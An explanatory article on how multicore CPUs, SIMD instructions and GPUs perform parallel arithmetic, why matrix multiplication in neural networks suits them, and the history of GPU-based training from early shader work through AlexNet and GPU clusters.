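# CPUs, SIMD Instructions and GPUs as Hardware for AI, and Whether Existing Machines Could Be Repurposed

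## How do multicore CPUs, SIMD instructions and GPUs compute in parallel, and why does this suit neural networks?

Most computers sold today can do many calculations at once. The central processing unit (CPU), the chip that runs ordinary programs, contains several cores, each running its own stream of instructions. Each core also has instructions that act on several numbers at once (SIMD, for single instruction, multiple data). Many machines also have a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip designed to compute many pixels of an image at the same time using many simple arithmetic units. Manufacturers added this hardware for purposes other than artificial intelligence, and researchers later found that neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI, run well on it.

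That raises the question of how much AI existing computers, bought for games, office work or science, could run or train. If somebody wrote a much more capable AI program, would there already be enough hardware to run many copies of it, a situation that writers on AI call a hardware overhang? Both answers depend on how parallel hardware does arithmetic and what kind of arithmetic a neural network needs.

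### Why processors went parallel

Until the early 2000s, most programs ran faster on each new computer. Chipmakers kept raising the clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second, and used extra transistors to run a single stream of instructions faster. *The Free Lunch Is Over* (Sutter, 2004) dates the end of this to about the beginning of 2003, when the clock speeds of Intel's new chips fell below their earlier trend. That trend would have produced a 10 GHz chip by early 2005, but the fastest chips ran at about 3.4 GHz, and Intel cancelled its plans for a 4 GHz chip in autumn 2004.

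The main obstacle was heat. Each time a circuit switches, it uses energy in proportion to C × V², where C is its electrical capacitance and V the supply voltage. The power a processor draws in switching is that energy times the clock frequency, times the share of circuits that switch in a given cycle. Smaller transistors have a smaller C, and if the voltage falls in step with their size, engineers can pack them more densely and clock them faster without making the chip hotter. However, *CPU DB* (Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, 2012), an analysis of 790 processors, found that from the mid-1990s voltage fell only roughly in proportion to the square root of transistor size, and later more slowly still. Between Intel's 80386 of the 1980s and its Pentium 4, the smallest features on the chip shrank 16-fold, the voltage fell fourfold and the clock frequency rose 200-fold. These changes should have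 raised the power per square millimetre by a factor of 16 × 200 / 4² = 200, but better circuit design held the increase to a factor of about 32. By roughly 2005 the industry had reached what engineers call the power wall.

Transistors kept getting cheaper and more numerous, so designers needed a use for them that did not depend on a faster clock. Under Pollack's rule, the speed of a single core grows only about as the square root of its complexity, which made it attractive to put several cores on a chip. Danowitz and colleagues found roughly this relation in their own data. A core with four times the circuitry runs a program perhaps twice as fast, while four copies of the original core can do four times the work. Multiple cores can also save power, because a circuit with a slower clock can usually work at a lower voltage. Two cores at half the clock speed and, say, 80% of the voltage complete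 as many cycles as one fast core, but by the power formula they draw only 2 × 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.64 of the power.

Parallel hardware speeds up a program only if the work can be divided. Sutter warned programmers that two 3 GHz cores do not make a 6 GHz core. The cores spend time keeping their views of memory consistent, and a program written as one stream of instructions can use only one of them. Amdahl's law gives the general limit. If a tenth of a program's running time cannot be split up, 100 cores make it about 9.2 times as fast (1 / (0.1 + 0.9/100)), and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. Programs with a great many independent calculations therefore gained the most from the new chips.

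### Cores, lanes and multiprocessors

A CPU core fetches instructions, decodes them and carries them out on its arithmetic units. Much of its circuitry exists to keep a single stream of instructions from stalling. The core predicts which way each branch in the program will go and starts on later instructions while earlier ones are still waiting for data. Because main memory is slow, it keeps recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip. *The Landscape of Parallel Computing Research*, a report from Berkeley, said that accessing main memory could take up to 200 clock cycles, while a multiplication took about four. All this circuitry lets a core run almost any kind of program well, but it also makes the core large, so fewer fit on a chip.

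SIMD instructions let a core operate on several numbers at once by widening its arithmetic hardware, without duplicating the rest of the core. *Scalar Arithmetic Multiple Data* (Anderson, Doyle and Gregg, 2018) describes a SIMD register as a fixed number of lanes, each holding one number. If a 64-bit register holds eight one-byte numbers, ordinary addition treats them as one long number and carries from each byte into the next. SIMD addition stops carries at the lane boundaries, producing eight separate sums. Supercomputers such as the Cray-1 had vector instructions in the 1970s, and general-purpose processors gained them in the 1990s with Intel's MMX (1996), the PowerPC chips' AltiVec (1997) and Intel's SSE (1999).

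With a SIMD instruction, the core gets several results from fetching and decoding a single instruction, which saves both power and chip area. But every lane has to perform the same operation, and the numbers should be next to one another in memory. Otherwise the core has to collect them first. *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010), a comparison of processors by engineers at Intel, reports that collecting four scattered numbers on a four-lane Intel chip from 2009 took 20 instructions in code written by a compiler and 13 in code written by an expert. These extra instructions often cancel most of the gain from using four lanes.

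GPUs take the same trade-off much further. Each pixel on a screen can be computed separately, and a pixel can finish slightly late as long as the whole frame appears on time. GPU designers could therefore leave out most of the machinery that speeds up a single stream of instructions and use the space for arithmetic units. *NVIDIA Tesla* (Lindholm, Nickolls and colleagues, 2008) explains the design that Nvidia, the leading maker of GPUs, introduced in 2006. Its building block is the multiprocessor, in which eight arithmetic units share one instruction unit. The programmer writes a thread, a short program that computes one pixel or one number. The hardware groups 32 threads into what Nvidia calls a warp and issues each instruction once for the whole warp. The eight units take four cycles to execute it for all 32 threads.

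The circuits that do this are close to SIMD circuits. Nvidia calls each arithmetic unit a "core", but it is more like a SIMD lane, and the multiprocessor is the closest equivalent to a CPU core. GPUs differ from SIMD mostly in how they are programmed. A SIMD programmer has to know how many lanes there are and arrange the data to fit, whereas a GPU programmer can write code for a single thread and let the hardware group the threads.

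A GPU copes with slow memory by keeping many warps in progress on each multiprocessor. Whenever one warp is waiting for data, the multiprocessor switches to another without delay. Nvidia's GTX 280, a graphics card from 2008, could hold 32 warps on each multiprocessor. If every warp has two arithmetic instructions to run between reads, and each instruction takes four cycles, the other 31 warps fill 31 × 2 × 4 = 248 cycles while the first one waits. With 32 threads per warp and 30 multiprocessors, the whole chip can have 30,720 threads in progress. A program that cannot supply thousands of threads leaves the GPU partly idle.

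GPUs also lose speed when the threads of a warp take different sides of a branch. The multiprocessor runs one side and then the other, switching off the threads that aren't on that side, so an even split between two equally long paths halves the speed. A single thread runs slowly, and fast memory on the chip is scarce. Each GTX 280 multiprocessor had a 16 KB shared buffer, while the Intel chip in the comparison by Lee and colleagues had 256 KB of second-level cache per core and another 8 MB shared by all four cores. Coordinating threads across the whole GPU is also slow, which delays programs that must stop often to combine results.

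### A neural-network layer as a matrix multiplication

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and turns it into another list. The first list might stand for the pixels of a photograph or a piece of text, and the last one for the network's answer. In the most common kind of layer, with n inputs x₁ to xₙ, the i-th output is

yᵢ = f(wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₙxₙ)

The w's are weights, which make up most of a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The function f is simple, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights form a table, or matrix, W with one row per output, and the sums in the brackets are the product of W and the vector x. To put several inputs through the layer, the program makes them the columns of a second matrix X and computes WX.

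The outputs of a matrix product do not depend on one another, so a CPU can give each core its own block of rows and each SIMD lane its own row within the block, and a GPU can give each output its own thread. Every output is computed by the same steps, without branches, so warps do not diverge, and the weights sit in memory in a regular order that suits SIMD. Lee and colleagues examined fourteen kinds of calculation and found matrix multiplication to be one of the easiest to split between threads and lanes. Neural networks also contain other steps, and their layers have to run in order because each needs the output of the one before. But matrix products account for most of the arithmetic in typical networks, and *AI Acceleration*, a textbook chapter on machine-learning hardware, lists them among the most demanding tasks in running a network.

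Neural network layers can be large enough to occupy any chip. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. Processing one input vector takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 33.6 million operations.

Inference is running a trained model on new inputs, and training is setting the model's parameters from data. A training program sends a group of examples forward through the layers and measures how far the answers are from the desired ones. It then works backwards, layer by layer, to compute the gradient, which is how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. It adjusts every weight a little and repeats the process with new examples. Going backwards through a layer takes two more matrix products, one for the gradients of its weights and one for the error signal that the previous layer needs. Each is about as large as the forward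 product, so training on an example takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as inference on it. Training also takes more memory, because the program has to store a gradient for every weight and keep each layer's intermediate results until the backward pass reaches that layer.

### Peak speed, worked out for two chips

The usual unit of arithmetic is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication of floating-point numbers (numbers with a fractional part). A chip's speed in FLOP/s is the number of these it does per second, and a GFLOP/s is a billion FLOP/s. The theoretical peak is the product of the number of cores or multiprocessors, the lanes in each, the operations each lane can do per cycle, and the clock speed.

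The two chips that Lee and colleagues compared date from 2008 and 2009. Both are slow by today's standards, but they are simple enough to work through by hand. Intel's Core i7-960 had four cores at 3.2 GHz, each with four lanes for 32-bit numbers, and could start an addition and a multiplication in the same cycle:

4 cores × 4 lanes × 2 operations × 3.2 GHz = 102.4 GFLOP/s

A program that used one core and no SIMD instructions could reach at most 2 × 3.2 = 6.4 GFLOP/s on the same chip, a sixteenth of the peak. Only software written or rewritten to run in parallel could use the rest.

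The GTX 280's peak speed depends on which operations one counts. Its thirty multiprocessors, with eight units each at 1.3 GHz, give about 311 GFLOP/s at one operation per unit per cycle. But each unit can multiply and add in one step, which counts as two operations, and each multiprocessor has eight more multipliers in the circuits that compute functions such as sines and logarithms. This makes 24 operations per multiprocessor per cycle, for a peak of 933 GFLOP/s. (The *GTX200* slides from the Hot Chips conference rounded this up to 1,000 GFLOP/s, at a slightly higher clock speed.) Few programs have the mix of operations needed to keep all those circuits busy, but programs can exceed the lower figure, since Lee and colleagues measured 364 GFLOP/s in matrix multiplication. By these peak figures, the graphics card was between three and nine times as fast as the CPU, with twice as many transistors.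 The average advantage they measured over their fourteen programs was 2.5 times.

### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline rule

A processor can reach its peak speed only if numbers arrive from memory fast enough. The maximum rate at which it can read them, called the memory bandwidth, was 32 GB per second for the i7-960's main memory and about 141 GB per second for the memory on the GTX 280's card. At four bytes per number, the CPU could fetch 8 billion numbers and perform 102.4 billion operations per second, so it had to do nearly 13 operations with each number it fetched to keep its arithmetic units busy.

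Williams, Waterman and Patterson, in *Roofline*, turned this into a general rule in 2008. They take the number of operations a program does for each byte it moves to or from main memory, which they call operational intensity and most later writers call arithmetic intensity. The rule is then

attainable speed = the lesser of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On a graph of speed against intensity, the limit rises in a straight line and then becomes flat. The corner is at the intensity equal to peak speed divided by bandwidth. For the i7-960 that is 102.4 / 32 = 3.2 operations per byte, and for the GTX 280 it is between 2.2 and 6.6, depending on which peak speed is used. A program whose intensity is below the corner is memory-bound, so faster arithmetic does not make it run faster.

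Williams and colleagues compare two generations of AMD's Opteron processor. The newer chip had twice as many cores and about four times the peak speed, but it used the same socket and memory channels. The corner therefore moved from about 1 operation per byte to 4.4. Programs with an intensity of 1 or less gained nothing from the extra cores.

The roof is also only an upper bound. Careless code falls well short of it, and two programs that do the same job on the same machine can easily differ in speed by a factor of eight. The older Opteron had a peak of 17.6 GFLOP/s, but a program that mixed additions and multiplications unevenly could reach 8.8 at best. If it also used neither SIMD instructions nor the processor's ability to overlap instructions, the limit dropped to 2.2.

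### Why batches make parallel hardware useful

Multiplying two n × n matrices produces n² outputs, each requiring n multiplications and about n additions, for a total of about 2n³ operations. The program reads two matrices and writes one, which moves 3n² numbers, or 12n² bytes at 32 bits per number. The intensity is therefore 2n³ / 12n² = n/6 operations per byte. For n = 1,024 that is about 171, far above the corner of either chip.

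Multiplying a matrix by a single vector, by contrast, takes 2n² operations, and the matrix alone takes up 4n² bytes, so the intensity is 0.5 operations per byte for any n. The program uses each weight it reads for only one multiplication and one addition. By the roofline rule, the i7-960 can then reach 32 × 0.5 = 16 GFLOP/s, less than a sixth of its peak, and the GTX 280 can reach about 70 GFLOP/s.

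A neural network that handles one input at a time does matrix-vector products. If it handles a batch of b inputs together, each weight that comes in from memory serves b times, and the intensity rises to about b/2 as long as b is small compared with n. For the layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the rule allows these speeds in GFLOP/s:

| Inputs per batch | Operations per byte | Core i7-960 | GTX 280 (peak taken as 311) | GTX 280 (peak taken as 933) |
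|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 16 | 70 | 70 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 64 | 281 | 281 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 102 | 311 | 562 |
| 16 | 7.9 | 102 | 311 | 933 |

The i7-960 takes about 2.1 milliseconds to read the layer's 67 MB of weights, but only 0.33 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one input. It can therefore process up to six inputs in the same time as one. Chips with more arithmetic capacity relative to their memory bandwidth need larger batches to use that capacity fully, and [chips designed for AI](#) need even larger ones.

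 Their matrix units, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in one instruction, add far more arithmetic than bandwidth.

The figure of n/6 assumes that each number is read from main memory only once, but large matrices do not fit in a cache, so programmers cut them into square blocks. Multiplying two blocks of side t takes 2t³ operations and brings in 2t² numbers, or 8t² bytes, while the block of results stays on the chip, so the intensity is t/4. Three blocks of 32 × 32 numbers take up 12 KB, which fits in the 16 KB buffer of a GTX 280 multiprocessor and gives 8 operations per byte, above the higher of the GPU's two corners. The GPU's lack of large caches, a handicap in many other programs, therefore has little effect on matrix multiplication.

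Training can use batches because all the examples are available beforehand. A company that serves many users can combine their requests into batches, but some users then have to wait. A person running a language model at home has only one request at a time. The model can process the whole prompt as a batch, because all the words are there from the start, but it generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, since each token depends on those before it. Generating the answer is therefore mostly matrix-vector multiplication, and memory bandwidth limits its speed. Quantization, which means storing the weights in fewer bits, helps because fewer bytes have to move for the same number of operations.

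### Four properties of a machine

Arithmetic speed, measured in FLOP/s, determines how fast training and large-batch inference run. Peak figures are comparable only if they are for the same number format and the software can use all the cores and lanes.

Memory capacity limits the size of the model a processor can hold. The GTX 280 card tested by Lee and colleagues had 1 GB, which about 250 million 32-bit parameters would fill. The host computer had 6 GB of main memory, enough for about 1.5 billion parameters, so its CPU could hold a larger model even though it was slower.

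Memory bandwidth limits inference for a single user. A model that uses all its weights for every token has to read them all from memory each time, so one with 1 GB of weights can generate at most 141 tokens per second on the GTX 280 and 32 on the i7-960.

When a job is too big for one chip or machine, its speed also depends on the interconnect, the links that carry data between chips or machines. Lee and colleagues excluded the time for copying data to the graphics card from their measurements, and noted that it can slow a real application considerably. Links between computers are much slower still. Machines that train one model together in the standard way exchange gradients after every step, which amount to 1 GB for a model with 250 million 32-bit parameters. The GTX 280 can read 1 GB from its own memory in about 7 milliseconds, while a network link of one gigabit per second needs 8 seconds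 to carry it.

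## How did graphics cards come to be used for machine learning?

Researchers began running neural networks on graphics cards in about 2003. The cards had recently become programmable, but programs could use them only through graphics software such as Microsoft's DirectX, which works with triangles, pixels and textures (images that the card spreads over surfaces). To multiply two matrices, researchers had to express the multiplication as instructions for drawing a picture.

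### Neural networks drawn as pictures

*GPU implementation of neural networks* (Oh and Jung, 2004) used this trick to find text in images. Its network took pixels from an 11 × 11 window and classified the pixel at the centre as text or background, so scanning one image meant running the same small network thousands of times. Oh and Jung collected many windows as the columns of a matrix X and stored X on the card as one texture and the weights W as another. Then they had the card draw a rectangle covering the whole screen. For the pixel in row i and column j, a short program called a pixel shader multiplied row i of W by column j of X and stored the sum as the pixel's colour. Another drawing pass applied the function f, and the finished picture became the input texture for the next layer.

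Oh and Jung's job took 0.53 seconds on an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro, against 11.74 seconds on a CPU (their table gives no unit, but seconds seem likely). The card was thus about 22 times faster, which they rounded to 20. Creating the textures took nearly nine-tenths of the card's time, and the arithmetic took only 0.06 seconds. But Oh and Jung named neither the CPU nor the software it ran, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the card. They also used the card only to run a finished network, which is easier than training one. In a survey of this early work, Gauntt (2010) describes similar efforts by Bohn and by Rolfes, who wrote part of the program in hand-tuned assembly code for the GPU.

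At Microsoft, Dave Steinkraus and Patrice Simard wanted to train neural networks on graphics cards because training a handwriting recogniser could take three weeks or more per language. They worked with Ian Buck of Stanford University, who soon moved to Nvidia. Their patent application, *System and method for accelerating and optimizing the processing of machine learning*, claims priority from December 2003. They published the results in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, 2005).

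A pixel shader can read from several textures, but it can write only to its own pixel and has no access to what the shader is computing for neighboring pixels. The card can therefore process pixels in any order, and as many at once as its hardware allows. Some operations are easy to write this way. To add two vectors, the shader reads one number from each and stores the sum. To transpose a matrix, it swaps the row and column coordinates before reading. Long sums are awkward because they combine numbers from many pixels. Steinkraus and colleagues used one shader to compute partial products and others to add them up in successive passes. A full training step used about twenty different shaders.

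Another difficulty was the link between the computer and the card, which carried 1 GB per second towards the card and much less in the other direction. The weights therefore stayed on the card throughout training, and the training images went over in groups of 1,000. Even so, a network's hidden layer (between input and output) needed at least 300 units to give the card enough arithmetic to do for each number that arrived.

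They had also considered other kinds of machine learning, including support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour search, but rejected those methods, which needed too many memory accesses. Neural networks suited the card much better, provided the weights stayed on it.

### A threefold gain, and half of that over good CPU code

Steinkraus and colleagues tested two cards on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. ATI's Radeon X800 was the faster of the two, but a network trained on it made about twice as many errors as one trained on the CPU. The card did its arithmetic in 24 bits, using 16 for a number's digits and the rest for its sign and scale. Training changes each weight by a tiny amount many thousands of times. With 16 binary digits, changes smaller than roughly one part in 100,000 of the weight are lost to rounding, and these losses add up. Running a trained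 network doesn't accumulate errors in this way, and the card's answers were then identical to the CPU's.

Nvidia's GeForce 6800 Ultra used 32-bit arithmetic and trained networks as accurately as the CPU. The table shows speeds relative to a 3 GHz Pentium 4 running ordinary code that the compiler had already optimised for SIMD instructions. The columns for Intel's library give speeds for the same CPU running Intel's tuned mathematical routines.

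| Hidden units | Training, Intel library | Training, Nvidia card | Running, Intel library | Running, Nvidia card | Running, ATI card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 600 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.4 |

The best usable training result was a speedup of 3.3 times over the ordinary code, but only 1.5 times over the library. At 600 hidden units the card and the library were almost equally fast, and at 200 the library was clearly faster. Its advantage came from the backward pass, which needs the transpose of the weight matrix. The ordinary code read that matrix in an order that used the cache poorly, and Intel's routines avoided this by working through it in small blocks. Steinkraus and colleagues could not tune their shaders in the same way because neither ATI nor Nvidia had published how its caches worked.

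A gain of 1.5 times would hardly justify writing twenty shaders, but much of their case for graphics cards was economic. Special hardware for machine learning, they wrote, usually ended in disaster. It was expensive, unreliable and badly documented, it became obsolete within a few years, and nobody without the same machine could use the results. One of the three had seen this happen several times, with analog chips, reprogrammable chips and parallel computers. A high-end graphics card, by contrast, cost between $200 and $500 and fitted into an ordinary PC. Each new generation ran old programs faster, and the latest upgrade had doubled the speed of their own. They expected the gap over CPUs to widen every year without any work on their part, because sales of consumer graphics cards were paying for the improvement.

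Simard then turned to convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in an image. *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (Chellapilla, Puri and Simard, 2006) rearranged each convolutional layer into a single matrix product. In outline, the program copies the patch of image under each filter position into a column of a matrix, then multiplies all the columns by the filters at once. With a tuned library on a CPU, this made the networks 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast. Pixel shaders on a GPU raised the gain to between 3.1 and 4.1 times, so most of the improvement was available without a graphics card.

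### What CUDA changed

In 2007 Nvidia released the first version of CUDA, a language similar to C for writing general programs that run on its GPUs. Programmers no longer had to express their calculations as graphics operations. They could also use parts of the chip that were unavailable to pixel shaders.

A CUDA programmer groups threads into blocks, and each block runs on one multiprocessor. The threads of a block can exchange numbers through the multiprocessor's small shared buffer and wait for one another before continuing. A sum that had needed several drawing passes now fits into one short program. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) includes a routine that smooths a grid of numbers with a filter of 21 × 21 weights. A block of 210 threads first copies the filter and a piece of the grid into the shared buffer. Once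 all the threads have finished copying, each adds up 21 products, and ten of them combine these partial sums into ten finished results. Several threads use each number in the buffer, but the chip fetches it from the card's main memory only once.

Programmers using CUDA still had to understand the hardware. Access to the card's main memory is much faster when neighbouring threads read neighbouring addresses, so programmers had to arrange their data accordingly. They also had to write many basic routines themselves. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA*, a University of Toronto report from CUDA's early days, reports finding no existing code for general two-dimensional convolution, only a routine from Nvidia for a simpler special case.

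The reported speedups nevertheless rose sharply. In *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, Scherer and Behnke (2009) claimed a speedup of two orders of magnitude for training convolutional networks. Some methods that Steinkraus and colleagues had ruled out also became practical, and by 2008 Catanzaro and others had run support vector machines on GPUs.

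### From more than a day to 29 minutes

In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), at Stanford, used CUDA to train much larger networks than anyone had been training. They worked on deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabelled data one layer at a time. To train a layer, the program computes the layer's outputs from an input, reconstructs the input from those outputs, and adjusts the weights so that the reconstructions come to resemble real data. Nearly all of this is matrix multiplication. The published deep belief networks they found had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters, and they wanted 100 million.

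Spreading the training of a deep belief network over many CPU cores or computers was difficult. Other learning methods usually give each core its own share of the examples, and a central program adds up the results. But a deep belief network learns from a few examples at a time, and each update starts from the weights produced by the previous one. Raina and colleagues therefore split up the work inside each update. In some steps, each block of threads handled one example, and each thread handled a single number within it.

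They found, as Steinkraus and colleagues had, that copying data could cancel the benefit of using the card. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 × 1,000 numbers took about 20 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent moving the matrices to the card and back. (They put the arithmetic at 0.5% of the time, which cannot be right for a GTX 280. The product takes 2 billion operations, which would need about 2 milliseconds, a tenth of the total, even at the card's peak of 933 GFLOP/s.) They therefore kept all the parameters in the card's memory throughout training, copied examples to it occasionally in large chunks, and copied the parameters back at the end. The card's 1 GB of memory therefore limited the size of the model.

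Their baseline was stronger than Oh and Jung's. They compared the GTX 280 with the 3.16 GHz dual-core CPU of the same computer, running the faster of two highly tuned mathematical libraries, and they counted the time for copying data. These are the times for one layer to process a million examples:

| Inputs × outputs | Weights (millions) | Dual-core CPU | GTX 280 | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
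| 576 × 1,024 | 0.6 | 497 s | 38.6 s | 12.9 |
| 1,024 × 4,096 | 4.2 | 2,987 s | 184 s | 16.2 |
| 2,304 × 16,000 | 36.9 | 93,586 s | 1,376 s | 68.0 |
| 4,096 × 11,008 | 45.1 | 125,381 s | 1,726 s | 72.6 |

Training the largest layer took 29 minutes on the graphics card and almost 35 hours on the CPU. A model of this size should be trained on tens of millions of examples, which would have taken the CPU weeks or months.

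Raina and colleagues attributed the higher speedups for large layers to the GPU, which can hide its memory delays better when it has more blocks to switch between. Their own timings suggest that most of the increase came from the CPU slowing down. From the second row of the table to the third, the number of weights grows about 9-fold, the GPU's time 7.5-fold and the CPU's time 31-fold. If the CPU had processed weights at the same rate as on the smaller layer, the speedup would have been about 19 instead of 68. Raina and colleagues did not explain the slowdown. The next section covers whether such comparisons were fair to CPUs.

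The speedup also depended on how the calculation was structured. In one design, the researchers connected each group of outputs to only a small patch of the image, so the program multiplied many small matrices instead of a few large ones. The graphics card ran this about 10 times as fast as the CPU, and the researchers could train a four-layer network with 96 million parameters. For sparse coding, a different method of finding patterns in unlabelled data, the card was 5 to 15 times as fast as the CPU.

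### An old algorithm with more computing power

Researchers had been trying increasingly complicated methods on the MNIST digits, and the best had an error rate of 0.39%. Cireşan and colleagues, in Lugano, Switzerland, asked whether a graphics card could make such complexity unnecessary. They built a large network of the plainest kind and trained it with the standard algorithm from the 1980s. To supply enough examples, they slightly rotated, stretched and bent all 60,000 training images afresh before every pass, so they rarely trained the network on the same image twice.

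They did not think a CPU could do this in reasonable time, and pointed out that SIMD instructions could speed up the work at most fourfold. They considered it hard to divide the work among a processor's cores, and harder still among computers, because of communication delays. On their GTX 280, the forward and backward passes ran 40 times as fast as on the CPU, and the image distortions ran 10 times as fast.

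Their best network had 12.1 million weights and trained for 114.5 hours. At a fortieth of the speed, training would have taken about six months. They updated the weights after each image, so the work consisted of matrix-vector products, whose speed was limited by memory bandwidth. The weights alone took up 48 MB, too much for a CPU's cache, so the card's higher memory bandwidth was valuable.

The network misclassified 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%. Cireşan and colleagues called this significantly better than the earlier record, but the difference is four digits, which could easily be chance. The more informative result is that such a simple method matched the complicated ones. Across four of their five networks, accuracy also rose with size, with the error rate falling from 0.49% with 1.3 million weights to 0.35% with 12.1 million. They concluded that progress in hardware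 might matter more than in algorithms, although they expected the best results from combining the two.

### AlexNet

MNIST images are small grey squares containing one digit each. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was a much harder test. Entrants in its yearly contest were given about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, and a program's answer counted as correct if the right category was among its five best guesses. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reported an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry, which relied on features designed by people. The paper's network, later known as AlexNet, led many computer vision researchers to switch to neural networks.

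Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, which were sold for gaming. Training took five to six days and went through the full set of images about 90 times. The network's 60 million parameters would fill only 240 MB, but with the gradients and the intermediate results for a batch of 128 images, training needed more than the 3 GB of memory on one card.

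Krizhevsky and colleagues therefore put half of the network on each card. The cards could read each other's memory directly, but they exchanged data only at certain layers to limit the traffic. Each half took input from both cards in the third layer, but only from its own card in the fourth and fifth. The divided network had an error rate 1.2 percentage points lower than a one-card network with half as many filters, and it took slightly less time to train. While the GPUs trained on one batch, the CPU prepared shifted and mirrored versions of the images for the next.

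The 15.3% figure came from averaging seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million images. A single network trained only on the contest images had an error rate of 18.2%, still far below its competitors' rates. Besides the hardware, changes to the network and its training also contributed. Krizhevsky and colleagues replaced the usual smooth function f with one that sets negative numbers to zero, which made learning six times as fast in a smaller test. They said they could not have experimented with such large networks without this change. They also randomly switched off half the units in two layers during training, which stopped the network from memorising its examples but doubled the number of training steps it needed.

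They reported no CPU timings, so their paper doesn't show how long AlexNet would have taken to train without graphics cards. A later section discusses whether somebody could have trained it several years earlier. They wrote that their network's size was limited mainly by the memory on the cards and the time they were willing to wait, and that they expected better results simply from faster GPUs and larger datasets.

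### A thousand machines against three

Google had instead used very large numbers of CPUs. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network of 1 billion parameters on 10 million images from YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 cores for three days. They wanted to see whether units would learn to respond to particular objects even though the images were unlabelled. The best single unit distinguished faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". Other units responded to cats and to human bodies.

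One copy of the network occupied 169 machines. Each unit received input from only a small region of the layer below, which reduced the data passed between machines. Five copies trained at the same time on different portions of the images. Each copy fetched the current parameters from central servers, computed a gradient from 100 images and sent it back without waiting for the other copies. A slow machine therefore delayed only its own copy, although the other copies might change the parameters in the meantime.

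Andrew Ng, a co-author of both this work and the 2009 Stanford study, then joined an attempt to repeat the result with graphics cards. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013; COTS stands for "commodity off-the-shelf") describes a cluster of 16 servers, each with four GTX 680 cards. Three of these servers, with twelve cards in total, could train a network of more than 1 billion parameters in a couple of days.

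The first program by Coates and colleagues ran at 300 GFLOP/s on cards capable of more than 1,000. It was slow because each unit was connected to its own small region of the image, which left the weight matrix mostly empty, and fast matrix routines need full matrices. The researchers changed the network so that whole groups of units shared the same region. This split the calculation into ordinary matrix products, and its three main steps ran at between 700 and 890 GFLOP/s.

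The cards also had to exchange data quickly. A card could compute a gradient from one image in milliseconds, but ordinary Ethernet took seconds to send it. Coates and colleagues therefore connected the cluster's consumer processors with InfiniBand, a type of network made for supercomputers, which carried up to 56 gigabits per second with very short delays. They also gave each card its own part of the image and of the neural network, so that the cards mostly had to exchange data along the borders between the parts.

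A network with 1.8 billion parameters trained in this way contained a unit that recognised faces with 88.2% accuracy. Google's figure was 81.7%, but the two aren't exactly comparable because the groups used somewhat different networks, training procedures and test images. Still, the graphics cards clearly did a similar job with far fewer machines.

Google's cluster probably had more arithmetic capacity than the twelve GTX 680 cards. If its 16,000 cores were about as fast as those of the Core i7-960, their combined peak was roughly 400 TFLOP/s (a TFLOP/s is 1,000 GFLOP/s), while the twelve cards could deliver about 12 TFLOP/s in well-written code. Unless Le and colleagues made many more passes over their images, most of the CPUs' capacity must have gone unused. The combined peak speed of many machines is therefore a poor guide to how large a model they can train together.

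With all 64 cards, Coates and colleagues trained a network of 11.2 billion parameters in about three days. Networks below a few hundred million parameters gained little from so many cards, because each card had too little work between exchanges. The largest network used the cluster well, but its best units were less accurate than the smaller network's, at 86.5% against 88.2% for faces and 69.4% against 73.0% for cats. Coates and colleagues had copied most of the design from Google's network, which was a tenth the size, and they thought networks this large might need new algorithms.

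## How well can ordinary CPUs do the work?

Google's 16,000 cores did far less work than their combined peak speed would suggest, and other early comparisons between CPUs and GPUs also left much of the CPU idle. A GPU's apparent speedup depends heavily on how well the CPU program is written, so the most useful comparisons use well-tuned programs on both.

### Why speedups of 100 shrank to 2.5

In 2010, when other researchers were claiming that GPUs ran parallel programs 10 to 1,000 times as fast as CPUs, Lee and colleagues at Intel compared a CPU, the Core i7-960, with a GPU, the GTX 280. They used fourteen calculations from fields such as science, finance, databases and games. They tuned most of these separately for each chip and used the best existing code for the rest. In matrix multiplication, the CPU reached 94 GFLOP/s, which was 92% of its theoretical peak, and the GPU reached 364 GFLOP/s,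 3.9 times as many. Across all fourteen calculations, the GPU was on average 2.5 times as fast. That average appears to be a geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme results. The ordinary average of the same ratios is about 3.6.

For five of the calculations, earlier studies had claimed much larger speedups:

| Calculation | Earlier claim | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid flow | 114 | 5.0 |
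| Option pricing by random sampling | 50 | 1.8 |
| Sparse matrix times vector | 50 | 1.9 |
| Fourier transform | 40 | 3.0 |
| Histogram | 40 | 1.7 |

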